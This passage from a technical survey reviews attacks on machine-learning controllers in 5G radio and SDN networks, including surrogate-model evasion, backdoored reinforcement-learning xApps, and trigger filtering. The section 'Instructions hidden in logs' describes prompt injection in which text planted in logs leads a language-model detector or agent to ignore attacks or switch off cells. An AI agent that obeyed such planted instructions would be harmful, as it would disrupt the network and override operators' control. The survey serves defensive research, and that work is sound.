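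A false report is harder to sustain if other equipment has measured the same thing. MARRS offers some evidence on this, as its accuracy was 99.2 percent with information from other cells and 91.7 percent without it. But the version that looked at each cell alone caught every attack, so the neighbours' reports could improve accuracy only by reducing false alarms. It remains untested whether they would expose an attacker whose reports look normal for her own cell.

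A more promising approach is to check whether sources agree, regardless of how large the reported numbers are. *Cross-Layer Detection of Wireless Misbehavior Using 5G RAN Telemetry and Operational Metadata* (2025) does this for phones that disrupt a cell while obeying the protocol. It notes that individual radio measurements fluctuate too much to be reliable signs of an attack. The same reasoning should apply to base stations, since a 3 percent exaggeration would be hidden by the normal variation in a single measurement.

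Phones can help because they measure cells they are not connected to. A phone in a neighbouring cell reports the attacker's signal through its own, uncompromised base station. *Applying Machine Learning on RSRP-based Features for False Base Station Detection* (2022) uses such reports in a simulation to find rogue stations, whose signals change the measurements that phones send to genuine stations. *Murat* (2021) proposes that phones also report what nearby cells broadcast and how often a cell has rejected them.

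These methods work better against rogue stations than compromised ones. A compromised station transmits from its usual location with its usual identity, so its signal looks the same as before the attack. Measurements from neighbouring phones could reveal a false report of signal strength, but those phones cannot count the users in the attacker's cell or measure its free capacity.

Phones in the attacker's cell have more information, but their reports pass through the compromised base station. How much the attacker can change depends on which part of the station she controls. The central unit decrypts phones' signalling, so an intruder there can rewrite their signal measurements. An intruder who controls only the distributed unit can falsify the load, but should not be able to alter the encrypted measurement reports without the central unit detecting it. Splitting the base station into these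 units adds suppliers and points of entry, but when only the distributed unit is compromised, it would also preserve the phones' measurements as an independent check on the station's reports.

The operator can also compare an inflated forecast with what happens after the phone moves, because the core counts the data each phone receives. If phones that move to one cell repeatedly get less than predicted, the operator has a reason to doubt that cell's reports. A single phone is weak evidence, since its user may just have stopped watching a video, and a 3 percent shortfall would take many handovers to establish. Neither *Rogue Cell* nor *KPI Poisoning* tests this comparison.

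Yu and colleagues object to any reliance on anomaly detectors, because the detectors need accurate data to work. They propose a small reporting program in the radio unit, backed by a security chip, that signs a record of the unit's settings and the commands it receives. Their prototype needed about 200 milliseconds per cycle. The signed record could reveal that someone had changed the radio unit's configuration or turned off its encryption. It would not verify a reported load of zero, because the distributed unit, which schedules the cell's traffic, can send a false figure even when every setting in the radio unit is correct.

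## Controllers of the radio network and the applications they run

An attacker can change a base station's load figure after it reaches the near-real-time RIC, even if the station reported it accurately. Anyone who can overwrite a record in the shared data layer, the RIC's common store, can change the input of every xApp that reads that record. This attacker can alter the data for any cell under the RIC, whereas an intruder in a base station can falsify only that station's reports.

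The attack surface consists of the store, the third-party applications that use it, and the companies that supply the applications or their models. The non-real-time RIC is exposed in the same way through its rApps and its databases of performance reports. The near-real-time RIC also sends analytics to authorised outside customers over the Y1 interface, and rApps can take in data from outside the network. A Y1 customer only receives data, but Gajjar and colleagues point out that the customer could use it to train a surrogate of a model inside the RIC.

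### How an application gets its access

Operators admit an application through a process called onboarding. In Gajjar and colleagues' account of the O-RAN Alliance's requirements, the supplier submits the xApp with a description and credentials, and the operator checks that nobody has altered the package. The xApp receives a certificate that ties its identifier to a key. When it connects, the xApp and the RIC verify each other's certificates, and the RIC must authenticate the xApp before letting it use the store. The SMO admits rApps in a similar way.

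Under role-based access control, the operator then assigns the application a role that determines what it may read and write. Attribute-based rules can narrow these permissions, for instance according to the application's function or the circumstances in which it runs.

These controls keep out anyone without a certificate, but they do not stop an application from misusing permissions it has. Suppose an operator lets the "analytics" role write cell records because one application in that role stores hourly averages. Every other application with the role can then overwrite the recorded load of any cell.

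Narrower roles would solve this problem except when the application's job is to write data. Gajjar and colleagues describe a malicious rApp that prepares and aggregates performance reports for other rApps. It needs write permission to do the work the operator installed it for, so its permissions would pass an audit.

An xApp's supplier may be malicious, or an intruder may have added code to an honest supplier's product. Gajjar and colleagues compare the RIC to a phone's app store, where malicious apps with disguised code get through vetting. If operators buy xApps from a similar marketplace, they will have the same difficulty detecting malicious code in software that controls a public network.

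Sources disagree on how easily an application can write to the store. Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, assume that a malicious xApp can read and write there, and cite a 2024 O-RAN Alliance study on the lack of robust authentication and authorisation for the RIC's databases. Gajjar and colleagues, however, cite requirements that make authentication mandatory. Both accounts can be correct, because software already running may not meet the requirements, and the interface to the store is not yet fully standardised. An audit of the O-RAN Software Community's code also found hard-coded passwords and insecure default settings. Neither Dayaratne's nor Gajjar's group examined the permissions in an operator's live RIC, so their experiments show what an application could do with write access but not how many applications have it.

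### The signal classifier in the reference software

Habler and colleagues' evasion attack on the random forest that grades signals, described earlier, assumes a malicious phone rather than a malicious application. The phone has excellent service, but the attacker wants the network to grade its signal as poor. The phone would alter its signal, check whether its serving cell changed, and repeat until it did. If many phones did this, the anomaly detector would produce a flood of alerts and the network would spend resources on needless handovers.

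The experiment covered only the central step of this scenario. The researchers attacked a release of the reference software that had no working SMO or throughput predictor and ran on a fixed dataset from a simulator, so they altered stored records and observed the model's grade directly. They illustrate one successful case and give no success rate or number of queries. They attacked only one classifier, whose regions for the four grades overlap. A model with cleaner boundaries might be harder to mislead.

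The attacker's access in this test is closer to a malicious xApp's than to a phone's. An xApp with write permission could change the stored record and might be able to read the returned grade. A phone could detect only whether it was handed over.

### Copying a model by watching it

Gajjar and colleagues assume an attacking application that can read another application's inputs, observe its decisions and write altered inputs. The attacking application does not know the target model's design or parameters and does not see its confidence scores. To prepare the attack, it records the inputs that the network produces in normal operation and the decision that follows each one. It sends no queries, so this preparation creates no suspicious data.

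The attacker splits these pairs into a training set and a validation set, with the same mix of decisions in each. She trains several neural networks of different designs, stopping each when it no longer improves, and keeps the one that most often matches the target's decisions on the validation set. In a test with 3,000 pairs from an xApp that classifies interference, DenseNet, a large image-recognition network, matched the target 99.6 percent of the time, while a single-layer network matched it 62.3 percent of the time.

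A surrogate that agrees more often with the target model can still produce a weaker attack. MobileNet, a lighter image network, agreed with the interference classifier only 82.8 percent of the time, against 98.8 percent for a third network, ResNet, but universal perturbations prepared on MobileNet did more damage. For the power-saving rApp, ResNet agreed slightly more often than MobileNet, and MobileNet again gave the stronger attack. An attacker who follows the selection rule may therefore choose the wrong surrogate, and she can find this out only by trying the attack on the target.

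### Why the change has to be ready in advance

In a loop of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, the attacker has to alter an input after it arrives in the store and before the xApp reads it. Gajjar and colleagues found that computing a separate change for one input with a single gradient step took 1.4 seconds with MobileNet and 4 seconds with DenseNet. At those speeds, 64.5 percent of the inputs would reach the xApp unaltered with MobileNet and 87.5 percent with DenseNet. Methods that take several gradient steps were slower.

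An attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance. She adds the current perturbation to each recorded input in turn. If the surrogate's decision does not change, she adds to the perturbation the smallest further change that would alter the decision, then shrinks the total if it exceeds the limit ε. She repeats the process until the perturbation changes the surrogate's decision on a large enough share of the recorded inputs.

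This advantage depends on the size of the surrogate. The timings are for images of 128 by 128 pixels and networks built for image recognition. An attacker who targets an xApp that reads a few radio measurements could use a far smaller surrogate, and might be able to compute a separate change for each input in time. Gajjar and colleagues also attacked such an xApp, but give no timings for it.

### Interference classification over the air

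The interference classifier ran on the O-RAN Software Community's near-real-time RIC, connected to a 4G base station and a phone built from software-controlled radios. A jammer transmitted a continuous signal on the phone's uplink frequency. If the xApp detects interference, the base station adapts its modulation and coding (how densely it packs bits into the signal and how much error protection it adds). Otherwise, it uses a fixed setting.

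One version of the xApp reads spectrograms, which are images of signal strength across time and frequency. Half of the 3,000 spectrograms contained interference, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The table shows the xApp's accuracy under attack.

| Attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate change for each input, DenseNet surrogate | 91.8% | 87.2% | 66.2% | 39.8% | 22.1% |
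| Universal perturbation, DenseNet surrogate | 99.4% | 98.8% | 89.2% | 74.5% | 37.3% |
| Universal perturbation, MobileNet surrogate | 99.3% | 96.9% | 92.7% | 84.7% | 59.8% |
| Universal perturbation, surrogate with the target's own design | 94.8% | 90.2% | 72.9% | 60.3% | 35.8% |

The universal perturbation had almost no effect when the changes were small. With the DenseNet surrogate, it pushed accuracy below chance only at ε = 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this limit lets the attacker change a pixel by half its full range.

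The columns are not entirely comparable, because a universal perturbation uses less of the allowed change. With DenseNet, the universal perturbation at ε = 0.5 was smaller on average than the separate changes at ε = 0.2 (0.159 against 0.194) but did more damage, leaving accuracy at 37.3 percent rather than 66.2 percent. Gajjar and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations are more effective at similar sizes for every copied design. Their ResNet results contradict this, with accuracy at 76.4 percent under the universal perturbation and 50.3 percent under separate changes.

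The researchers used MobileNet to test network performance, because separate changes for each input came too late for most inputs when generated with DenseNet. Without an attack, the xApp recognised the interference and the base station adapted its transmissions. With the universal perturbation, the xApp missed the interference and the base station kept its fixed setting. Throughput fell and the share of data blocks with errors rose. The separate changes had an inconsistent effect because the xApp received many inputs unaltered and classified them correctly. Gajjar and colleagues present the results as curves without averages, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

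The other version of the xApp reads four measurements: signal-to-noise ratio, throughput, block error rate, and the modulation and coding in use. It was 97.9 percent accurate before the attack. A surrogate trained on 1,455 observed decisions agreed with it 97.7 percent of the time, and a universal perturbation also misled this version.

The attack performed about as well as an earlier white-box attack on the spectrogram version, but needed an ε about 0.09 larger. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore gives little protection against an application that can observe the model's inputs and decisions. This supports assuming that the attacker knows the model and focusing on what data she can write.

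### Switching off cells in an emulator

The power-saving rApp reads how much of its radio capacity each cell has used over the last 12 time steps. Gajjar and colleagues trained and attacked the rApp's model on 40 days of data from a real city network, recorded every 15 minutes. Their targeted perturbation is designed to make the rApp issue a particular one of its six commands.

| Surrogate | Chosen command, ε = 0.1 | Any wrong command, ε = 0.1 | Chosen command, ε = 0.5 | Any wrong command, ε = 0.5 |
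|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target model itself (white-box) | 18.7% | 33.1% | 78.6% | 95.3% |
| MobileNet | 14.6% | 25.2% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| ResNet | 1.4% | 16.1% | 59.1% | 89.6% |
| DenseNet | 1.7% | 16.6% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

Forcing a particular command is harder than causing some error, and raising ε, the limit on how much the input can be changed, does not always help. With DenseNet, the success rate for the chosen command fell to zero at ε = 0.2 before rising again. The researchers suggest that values reached the edge of the permitted range, which cut off part of the change.

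Time matters less here because the rApp's decisions are minutes or hours apart. Computing separate changes for 500 inputs with DenseNet and a multi-step method took almost 30 minutes, a rate of about 250 inputs per 15-minute interval. An attacker could mislead decisions about a few hundred sites this way, but would need a universal perturbation or more computers to attack thousands.

To measure the damage, the researchers ran the rApp on a commercial emulator with one base station, three coverage cells and six capacity cells. The attack made the rApp switch off two capacity cells at the busiest time. The users of those cells moved to the coverage cell, which became overloaded, and download throughput dropped sharply. The researchers show the drop in a graph but don't state its size.

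An attacker with write access could also use the simpler method from the energy-saving example and report the busy cells as nearly idle. Gajjar and colleagues do not compare their perturbations with such false reports, so the experiment does not show how much the perturbations add. They would be most useful where a report of an empty cell would attract attention, but at ε = 0.5, where the attack works best, the altered values may attract attention too.

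### Adversarial training and distillation

Gajjar and colleagues tested two defences that add no delay when the model makes a decision. Defensive distillation trains a second model on the first model's outputs, which is meant to smooth the boundaries between classes and give an attacker weaker gradients. The other defence was adversarial training, which for the interference xApp used 1,500 clean examples and 10,500 altered by seven different amounts.

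Distillation hardly helped. The attacker only had to increase the average size of her change by 0.05, probably because her surrogate had learned the distilled model's boundaries from its decisions. With adversarial training, she had to increase it by 0.16, and the attack still succeeded at an average change of 0.35. The conditions favoured the defender, because he prepared the training examples with the same surrogate design that the attacker used. For the power-saving rApp, adversarial training was again the better defence overall, although distillation did better against small changes.

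Forcing the attacker to make larger changes helps only if something else in the network rejects them. Gajjar and colleagues propose anomaly detection on the store's data, regular audits of permissions, and monitoring or attestation of applications after installation, but they tested none of these.

### A backdoor in an application that divides capacity

A supplier who trains the xApp's model can train it to make wrong decisions. Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025), in *How to Poison an xApp*, planted a backdoor in an xApp that divides a base station's capacity among three slices. The model is trained by reinforcement learning. It chooses an allocation, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters to get higher rewards. The reward rises as each slice's capacity gets closer to what its phones request.

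The base station has 50 blocks of capacity, and the xApp chooses among 21 ways of dividing them. The attacker wants the broadband slice to receive 3 blocks, the smallest amount in the data, whenever the trigger appears. During training, she adds the trigger to some observations and changes the rewards to favor this allocation.

The researchers tried two triggers. One uses values within the normal range, 19 connected phones and a power headroom (the transmission power a phone reports it has left) of 15. Neither value occurs in the training data, where the number of phones otherwise ranges from 1 to 20 and the headroom is always 0 or 31. The other trigger uses impossible values, such as a throughput of −2.

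They also compared two poisoning methods. TrojDRL changes the reward by a fixed amount at each poisoned step. SleeperNets waits until a training episode is over, then sets the reward changes based on how the episode went. With TrojDRL, the trigger produced the chosen allocation less than 1 percent of the time. The table gives the results for SleeperNets.

| Share of observations poisoned | Success with in-range trigger | Success with impossible trigger |
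|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The attacker therefore gains nothing by using impossible values, since the in-range trigger works equally well and passes a simple range check that would reject them. A stricter check could reject combinations that never occurred in training, but it could also reject legitimate data, because a real cell may well have 19 phones at some point.

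More poisoning does not always make an attack more effective. Lacava and colleagues are unsure why the attack collapsed at a poisoning rate of 25 percent. One of their explanations is that the model learned to give three blocks to the broadband slice whether or not the trigger was present. An operator would notice this in testing and reject the xApp.

### How the trigger arrives

After the operator installs the xApp, the supplier still has to get the trigger into a live input. Lacava and colleagues describe two ways to do this. An accomplice can add the trigger to performance reports in the central or distributed unit, or on the E2 link, before they reach the RIC. Alternatively, another application on the RIC can add the trigger to genuine data in the shared store, or as the xApp retrieves the data.

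The first route requires no access to the RIC, and in principle producing the trigger might not require an intrusion. Phones report their own power headroom, so a supplier could choose a trigger that a few modified phones can produce. The researchers did not test this.

Lacava and colleagues tested the poisoned xApp on Colosseum, a large emulator in which real radios exchange signals through simulated channels. For the first 21 seconds, the xApp gave the broadband slice about 30 blocks. After the trigger appeared, it mostly gave 3, and the phone's throughput fell by 87 percent on average. About one trigger in ten failed, so the xApp occasionally returned to a larger allocation. They call the 87 percent an average degradation of network performance, but they measured it on one phone in one slice. The more important result is that a backdoor planted with recorded data can still work on a running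 controller.

### Filtering out the trigger

An operator that buys a finished xApp may be unable to inspect or retrain its model. In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) instead propose filtering each input before it reaches the xApp, to remove the parts that rarely appear in normal data.

The filter works because radio measurements tend to rise and fall together. Suppose two measurements, rescaled to the same units, are always equal in clean data. Every clean input then lies on a line, for example at (1, 1) or (2, 2). The filter projects each input onto this line by replacing both numbers with their average.

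- A trigger that adds (0.5, −0.5) turns (1, 1) into (1.5, 0.5). The average is 1, so the filter restores (1, 1) and the trigger is gone.
- A trigger that adds (−1, −1) turns (1, 1) into (0, 0). This point is on the line, so the filter leaves it alone and the trigger reaches the xApp.
- A trigger that adds (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), which the filter changes to (0.5, 0.5). Half of the shift remains.

The general rule has the same form. Let s be the clean input, measured from the average of clean data, d the trigger and P the projection:

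P(s + d) = P(s) + P(d)

The trigger disappears if P(d) is zero, meaning that it has no component in the directions of normal variation. In Uddin and colleagues' system, each input has 160 numbers, from eight measurements over 20 time steps, and the projection keeps the 20 directions in which clean data vary most. The system also raises an alarm when the distance between an input and its projection exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that 1 percent of the clean calibration data exceed it, so an operator should expect roughly one false alarm per hundred normal inputs.

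The method assumes that the operator can collect clean data by running the xApp in a trusted environment without triggers, and that the trigger lies outside normal variation. In the main test, the filter restored all of the performance lost to four backdoor attacks, and it worked even with eight clean samples. But the researchers built these triggers to fit the second assumption by removing every component that lay within normal variation, so the filter was almost certain to remove them.

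A separate test dropped this restriction. The triggers lowered data rates and raised error rates, as a bad radio connection would. The autoencoder in the last column, trained on clean inputs, replaces each input with its reconstruction.

| Backdoor attack | Size of the trigger's part outside normal variation, relative to the whole | Performance recovered by projection | Performance recovered by autoencoder |
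|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

For the last three attacks, the filter's alarm was also little better than chance. For TrojDRL, the triggered inputs often lay closer to normal variation than the clean ones. A small neural network separated clean from triggered inputs perfectly, but it was trained on examples of the triggers, which an operator with a newly purchased xApp would not have. The autoencoder is more promising because it needs only clean data, but nobody in this study designed a trigger to evade it.

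Uddin and colleagues suggest that operators can judge how well the filter protects them by the share of the trigger that falls outside normal variation. But an operator can calculate this share only for a trigger it already knows. The supplier, who chooses the trigger, can study similar data and choose one that resembles a weak signal.

The calibration data must also be free of triggers. When the researchers mixed 10 percent of triggered inputs into it, recovery from the unrestricted BadRL trigger fell from 99.9 percent to zero, because the filter treated the trigger as normal variation.

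All these tests used recorded data and an xApp with only two actions, one that maintains service and one that harms it. This simplification may affect the results. TrojDRL failed against Lacava and colleagues' xApp with 21 allocations but produced the harmful action every time in the unrestricted test here. The eight measurements leave out the number of phones and the power headroom, so the tests do not show whether the filter would remove Lacava and colleagues' in-range trigger.

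### Look-alike characters

Some xApps read text rather than measurements. A phone and the network exchange named messages when they set up a connection, and an anomaly detector can look for attacks in the sequence of names and identifiers. A malicious xApp that can write to the store could replace a Latin "C" in a message name with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, which a computer would treat as a different name.

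Dayaratne and colleagues tested this on 1,016 messages recorded from four models of phone and from the Colosseum emulator. Twenty messages belonged to denial-of-service attacks, and the researchers had added 17 of these. They trained ten autoencoders, which processed between one and ten messages at a time. On unaltered messages, most of the autoencoders had an F1 score above 0.75. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect detector scores 1.) The researchers then altered five messages, two from attacks and three normal. All ten detectors crashed on the first altered message they received.

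This failure differs from evasion because the autoencoders never made a wrong decision. The software that converts message names into numbers had no entry for the new name and crashed. Dayaratne and colleagues note that error handling could prevent the crash, but they worry that the detector would then skip the altered messages. The software could raise an alarm instead, because the standards define the names of these messages and an unknown name is itself a sign of a fault or tampering. The experiment is therefore better evidence of fragile software than of a weakness in learned detectors.

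The researchers propose an alternative detector based on a language model. They gave Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, a description of the task and the latest messages, and asked it to label the new message as normal or anomalous. It processed all 1,016 messages, including the five altered ones, without crashing.

The language model performed poorly, with an F1 score between 0.087 and 0.319 depending on how many messages it received at a time. A detector that raised an alarm for every message would score about 0.04. The autoencoders scored much higher, but the comparison is not exact because they were tested on only part of the data. The paper does not report whether the language model recognised the two altered attack messages, as a defence against this manipulation would have to. Better instructions to the model might improve the results, as the researchers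 expect, but they did not measure this.

The model took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per message on a powerful graphics processor. This fits within the RIC's upper limit of 1 second but not within a 10-millisecond loop. The model could check between 14 and 33 messages a second if it handled them one at a time.

### Instructions hidden in logs

A language model can process an altered name because it accepts any text, but this also gives an attacker a new way to influence it. Dayaratne and colleagues' design puts the task description and the data from the store into the same prompt, the text that the model receives. The model cannot reliably distinguish the operator's sentences from those in the data. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker who can write text into the data could add a sentence instructing the model to treat the following messages as normal.

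Prompt injection is a form of evasion, because the model does not change. The attacker does not need a surrogate model or gradients, but does need a field that can hold free text. Log entries, error messages and device names often can, unlike numeric fields such as a cell's load.

Writing to a log may also require fewer permissions than changing a performance report. Habler and colleagues list logging among the basic services the RIC platform provides to applications. A malicious xApp could therefore log an invented error to place text where a language model will read it. Strict limits on who may alter cell records would not prevent this.

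The damage a hidden instruction can do depends on how the model's output is used. Dayaratne and colleagues' detector only labels messages, so a hidden instruction could at worst make it miss attacks or raise false alarms. An operator could also build an agent, a language model that reads logs and telemetry, diagnoses faults and issues commands. A hidden instruction might lead the agent to switch off a cell or give another application more permissions, if the agent is allowed to do so. An xApp without permission to control cells could in effect control them through the agent.

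This risk follows from how language models take in text, but none of the experiments described here measured it. Dayaratne and colleagues altered characters but did not insert instructions, so their finding that the model keeps running does not show whether it would follow inserted instructions. For a detector that reads only message names and identifiers, checking names against the standard list would also leave little room for a hidden sentence, but free-text logs have no such list.

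## SDN switches that misreport traffic

The SDN controller directs traffic between the base stations and the core, but its data about that traffic comes only from the switches' reports. An attacker who controls a switch can therefore falsify the inputs of any model that uses this data.

### What the controller learns from its switches

Each port and each forwarding rule has its own counters, and the controller computes traffic rates from the differences between successive readings.

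*Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2015) describes how the controller uses topology messages to determine which switches are connected. The controller gives a switch a discovery packet that names the switch and one of its ports. The switch sends the packet out, the neighbour that receives it returns it to the controller, and the controller records a link between the two switches.

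The controller also receives samples of new flows. When a packet matches no rule, the switch forwards it to the controller and waits for instructions. The controller learns from this packet which port the sending machine is attached to.

A routing model predicts congestion from the counters and chooses paths across the recorded topology. A traffic classifier uses packet sizes and timing to infer the type of a flow, such as video or web browsing, so the controller can prioritize it correctly. An intrusion detector looks for unusual patterns, such as thousands of new connections to one server.

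### The host and the switch

An attacker on a host (a computer attached to the network) can only send traffic. She may choose traffic that misleads a model, but uncompromised switches still count it accurately. An attacker who has compromised a switch can alter both the traffic and the switch's reports about it. She can discard, delay, copy or divert packets and then report counters that show none of this. Encrypting the link to the controller does not stop her, for the same reason it does not stop a compromised base station.

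Meier, Holterbach and colleagues (2019), in *(Self) Driving Under the Influence*, distinguish three attackers: one on a host, one who intercepts a link, and one with an operator's control over the whole network. A single compromised switch falls between the last two. Someone who intercepts a link can discard packets, but the uncompromised switches at its two ends would report different counts.

CISA found modified firmware on backbone routers, so intruders have reached equipment of this kind. An intruder who controls a switch can copy or discard any traffic that passes through it, so she needs false counters only to attract traffic that would otherwise take another path. If her switch reports a falsely low load, a routing model may send more flows through it.

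### False locations and false links

Hong and colleagues used compromised hosts to corrupt the controller's view of the network topology. In one attack, a host sends packets under the hardware address of a web server. The controller records that the server has moved and directs the server's traffic to the attacker. In a test with Floodlight, an open-source controller, new visitors to the server reached the attacker's copy. Servers are the easiest targets because they mostly wait for requests and so send few packets of their own that would correct the record.

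The other attack fabricates a link between two switches. The attacker forges a discovery packet, or relays a genuine one from one switch to the other through a compromised host. In one test, the controller shut down a real port because the false link appeared to form a loop, and users behind that port lost their connection. In another, the controller routed traffic over the false link, and the host that secretly relayed the traffic could read it. Hong and colleagues ran the attacks on an emulator and a small hardware testbed, and found the weaknesses in all eight open-source controllers they examined.

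These attacks target the fixed-rule services that track hosts and links, not a learned model. But a routing model that takes the resulting map as input would plan paths over false links, which is evasion.

Hong and colleagues' defence, TopoGuard, accepts a host's move only if the host's old port has gone down and the host no longer answers there. It also checks the origin of discovery packets and rejects those from ports where it has detected ordinary host traffic. In their tests, TopoGuard had little effect on the controller's normal operation.

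TopoGuard's checks work against hosts but depend on uncompromised switches. A compromised switch could falsely report that a port had gone down, and it is allowed to handle discovery packets. A cryptographic signature on each packet would prove that the controller wrote it, but not which path it took, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that signatures do not stop relaying. Two compromised switches could therefore pass signed packets to each other through a tunnel and appear to be neighbours.

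The problem is still open. *Effective Topology Tampering Attacks and Defenses in Software-Defined Networks* (Skowyra, Xu and colleagues, 2018) returned to both attacks, and *Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization* (2026) proposes another redesign of the discovery procedure.

### Rerouting by sending traffic

Meier and colleagues compare newer, traffic-driven networks with the telephone system of the 1960s. Callers used devices called blue boxes to imitate control tones and make free long-distance calls, until the telephone companies moved control signals to a separate channel. A network that changes its routes in response to ordinary traffic has the same weakness, because anyone who can send packets can influence its control.

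The main example is Blink, a system that runs inside a switch and reroutes traffic when a path seems to have failed. For each destination, Blink monitors a sample of 64 flows. If half of them retransmit packets, it switches to another path. Blink replaces a monitored flow when the flow ends or sends no packets for 2 seconds, and it renews the whole sample every 8.5 minutes.

The attacker's flows never go silent, so once Blink has picked one it stays in the sample until the next renewal. In recorded internet traffic to one destination, a legitimate flow stayed for 8.37 seconds on average. Each place in the sample therefore changes hands about 61 times in 8.5 minutes if only legitimate flows occupy it. If 5.25 percent of the flows are malicious, the chance that a malicious flow has taken a given place by the end is

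1 − (1 − 0.0525)⁶¹ ≈ 0.96

The attacker needs to fill only half the places among the flows that the switch monitors. In emulated runs with 2,000 legitimate and 105 malicious flows, this took about 200 seconds, after which the attacker could trigger rerouting with false retransmissions. Meier and colleagues consider 5 percent of the traffic to a popular destination substantial, but think a small botnet could generate it.

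Blink uses a fixed threshold, not a learned model, so the experiment shows the risk of acting on unverified traffic. A model trained to recognise failures from the same retransmissions would receive the same false data.

### Evading an intrusion detector

Aiken and Scott-Hayward (2019) tested evasion attacks on Neptune, an intrusion detector they built for SDN that can use different kinds of classifier. The attack traffic was a SYN flood, in which the attacker overwhelms a server with requests to open connections. When their test tool, Hydra, altered a few traffic features, Neptune's detection rate fell from 100 percent to zero across several classifiers.

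The result covers a single type of flood. An attacker on a host also has to change the traffic to change its features, and slowing a flood to make it look harmless may reduce the damage it does. A compromised switch could avoid this trade-off by forwarding the flood unchanged and falsifying the counts from which the detector computes its features. Aiken and Scott-Hayward's result suggests that a few false values might be enough to evade the detector, although a switch could alter only the features that depend on its own reports.

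### Poisoning a defender that learns

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a switch that misreports traffic. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has to stop an intruder from spreading to a critical server while keeping as many nodes as possible safe and connected to that server. The researchers emulated a network of 32 nodes and 48 links under the OpenDaylight controller.

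At each step, the agent reads 80 binary values that indicate whether each node is compromised and whether each link is on. It then chooses one of 68 actions, such as isolating a node or moving the server. Without poisoning, two agents trained by different methods preserved 21 and 20 nodes. The agents keep learning during operation, so false data can enter their training.

In the first attack, the researchers reversed the sign of 5 percent of the rewards, choosing those that would increase the training error most. Learning took longer, but the agent still found the best actions. In the second, at each step they made one compromised node appear clean and one clean node appear compromised. The average number of preserved nodes fell from 21 to 3.3 for one agent and from 20 to 4.9 for the other.

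The comparison does not prove that false states are inherently more damaging than false rewards, because the false-state attack altered every training experience and the false-reward attack altered only one in twenty. When the researchers restricted the false states to the first three steps of each training episode, the attack did less damage but still worked.

Han and colleagues point out that the strongest version of the attack is unrealistic, because an attacker who can pick any two nodes at each step must be able to falsify reports about many of them. They therefore repeated the test with two fixed nodes that could falsely appear clean and two that could falsely appear compromised. The agents still preserved, on average, less than half as many nodes as without an attack. The attack was only slightly less effective when the attacker chose the false states with a surrogate model instead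 of the target model.

In this restricted test, the intruder had controlled every node that falsely appeared clean from the start. If nodes report their own condition, a compromised switch could carry out this part of the deception by itself. The other part, a false alarm about an honest node, would have to come from another source, such as the detection system that informs the agent.

Han and colleagues also tried a countermeasure. Whenever the agent deliberately chose an action and received a positive reward, they raised that reward by 5 percent to reinforce the good behaviour that the attacker was trying to disrupt. This made one of the agents much less vulnerable, but they call the result preliminary, and the attacker in the test did not adapt to the defence.

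Some newer work leaves out this attacker. *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (2026) places learning agents in the switches and lets a language model adjust the policy that governs them. The paper assumes that the attacker can only send traffic and that switch software, counters and rewards are trustworthy, on the grounds that traffic overload is the dominant operational risk. Overload may be the more common attack, but tests that assume trustworthy counters cannot show how the agents would respond to a false one.

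### Comparing counters between neighbours

A controller can check a switch's counters against those of its neighbours. *Detecting disruptive routers* (Bradley, Cheung and colleagues, 1998) used this idea in WATCHERS, a protocol for finding routers that drop or misroute packets. The protocol relies on conservation of flow, the principle that data entering a router must leave it unless the router is its destination.

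Suppose switches A, B and C are connected in a row, and only B is compromised. A sends 100 units of traffic to B, which discards 40 and forwards 60 to C. A reports sending 100 units and C reports receiving 60, but B can choose among several false or partly true reports.

| B's report | Compared with A | Within B | Compared with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received 100, sent 100 | Agrees | Balances | 100 sent, 60 received |
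| Received 100, sent 60 | Agrees | 40 missing | Agrees |
| Received 60, sent 60 | 100 sent, 60 received | Balances | Agrees |

No report from B passes all three comparisons, because B cannot change the figures from A and C. The same test detects a switch that understates its load to attract traffic. If B forwards all 100 units but reports 40, its figure will not match those of its two neighbours.

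The test identifies a suspicious pair of switches but does not show which one, if either, is at fault. If B had actually sent 100 units and C had discarded 40 and reported receiving 60, the controller would have the same figures as in the first row. A damaged cable between the switches could also produce them.

### Evidence from a production network

Counters in real networks never match exactly, because switches read them at slightly different moments and some packets are lost or still in transit. In *CrossCheck*, Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in a large cloud company's wide-area network. On 95 percent of links, the counters at the two ends were within 4 percent of each other. Incoming and outgoing traffic matched more closely, to within 0.21 percent at 95 percent of routers.

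The more precise comparison is of little use against false reports, because all its figures come from the suspected router and an intruder can make them match. The comparison between neighbours is harder to cheat but less precise. In the example, B could discard 3 units out of 100 without the loss standing out from normal differences.

CrossCheck is a system for catching software faults before they mislead an SDN controller. At the company studied, incorrect inputs caused over a third of the major outages in five years. In one, a faulty update removed about a third of the available capacity from the controller's map. The controller computed the best paths for the incomplete map, which caused congestion. Fixed plausibility checks missed the error because every region still had some capacity.

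Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck alongside the production network for four weeks. It detected the one known case of incorrect input and raised no false alarms in normal operation. In simulations, it detected every case in which the traffic-demand figures were wrong by 5 percent or more. This is strong evidence that comparing independent measurements is practical on a large network, but the faults were accidental, not chosen to escape detection.

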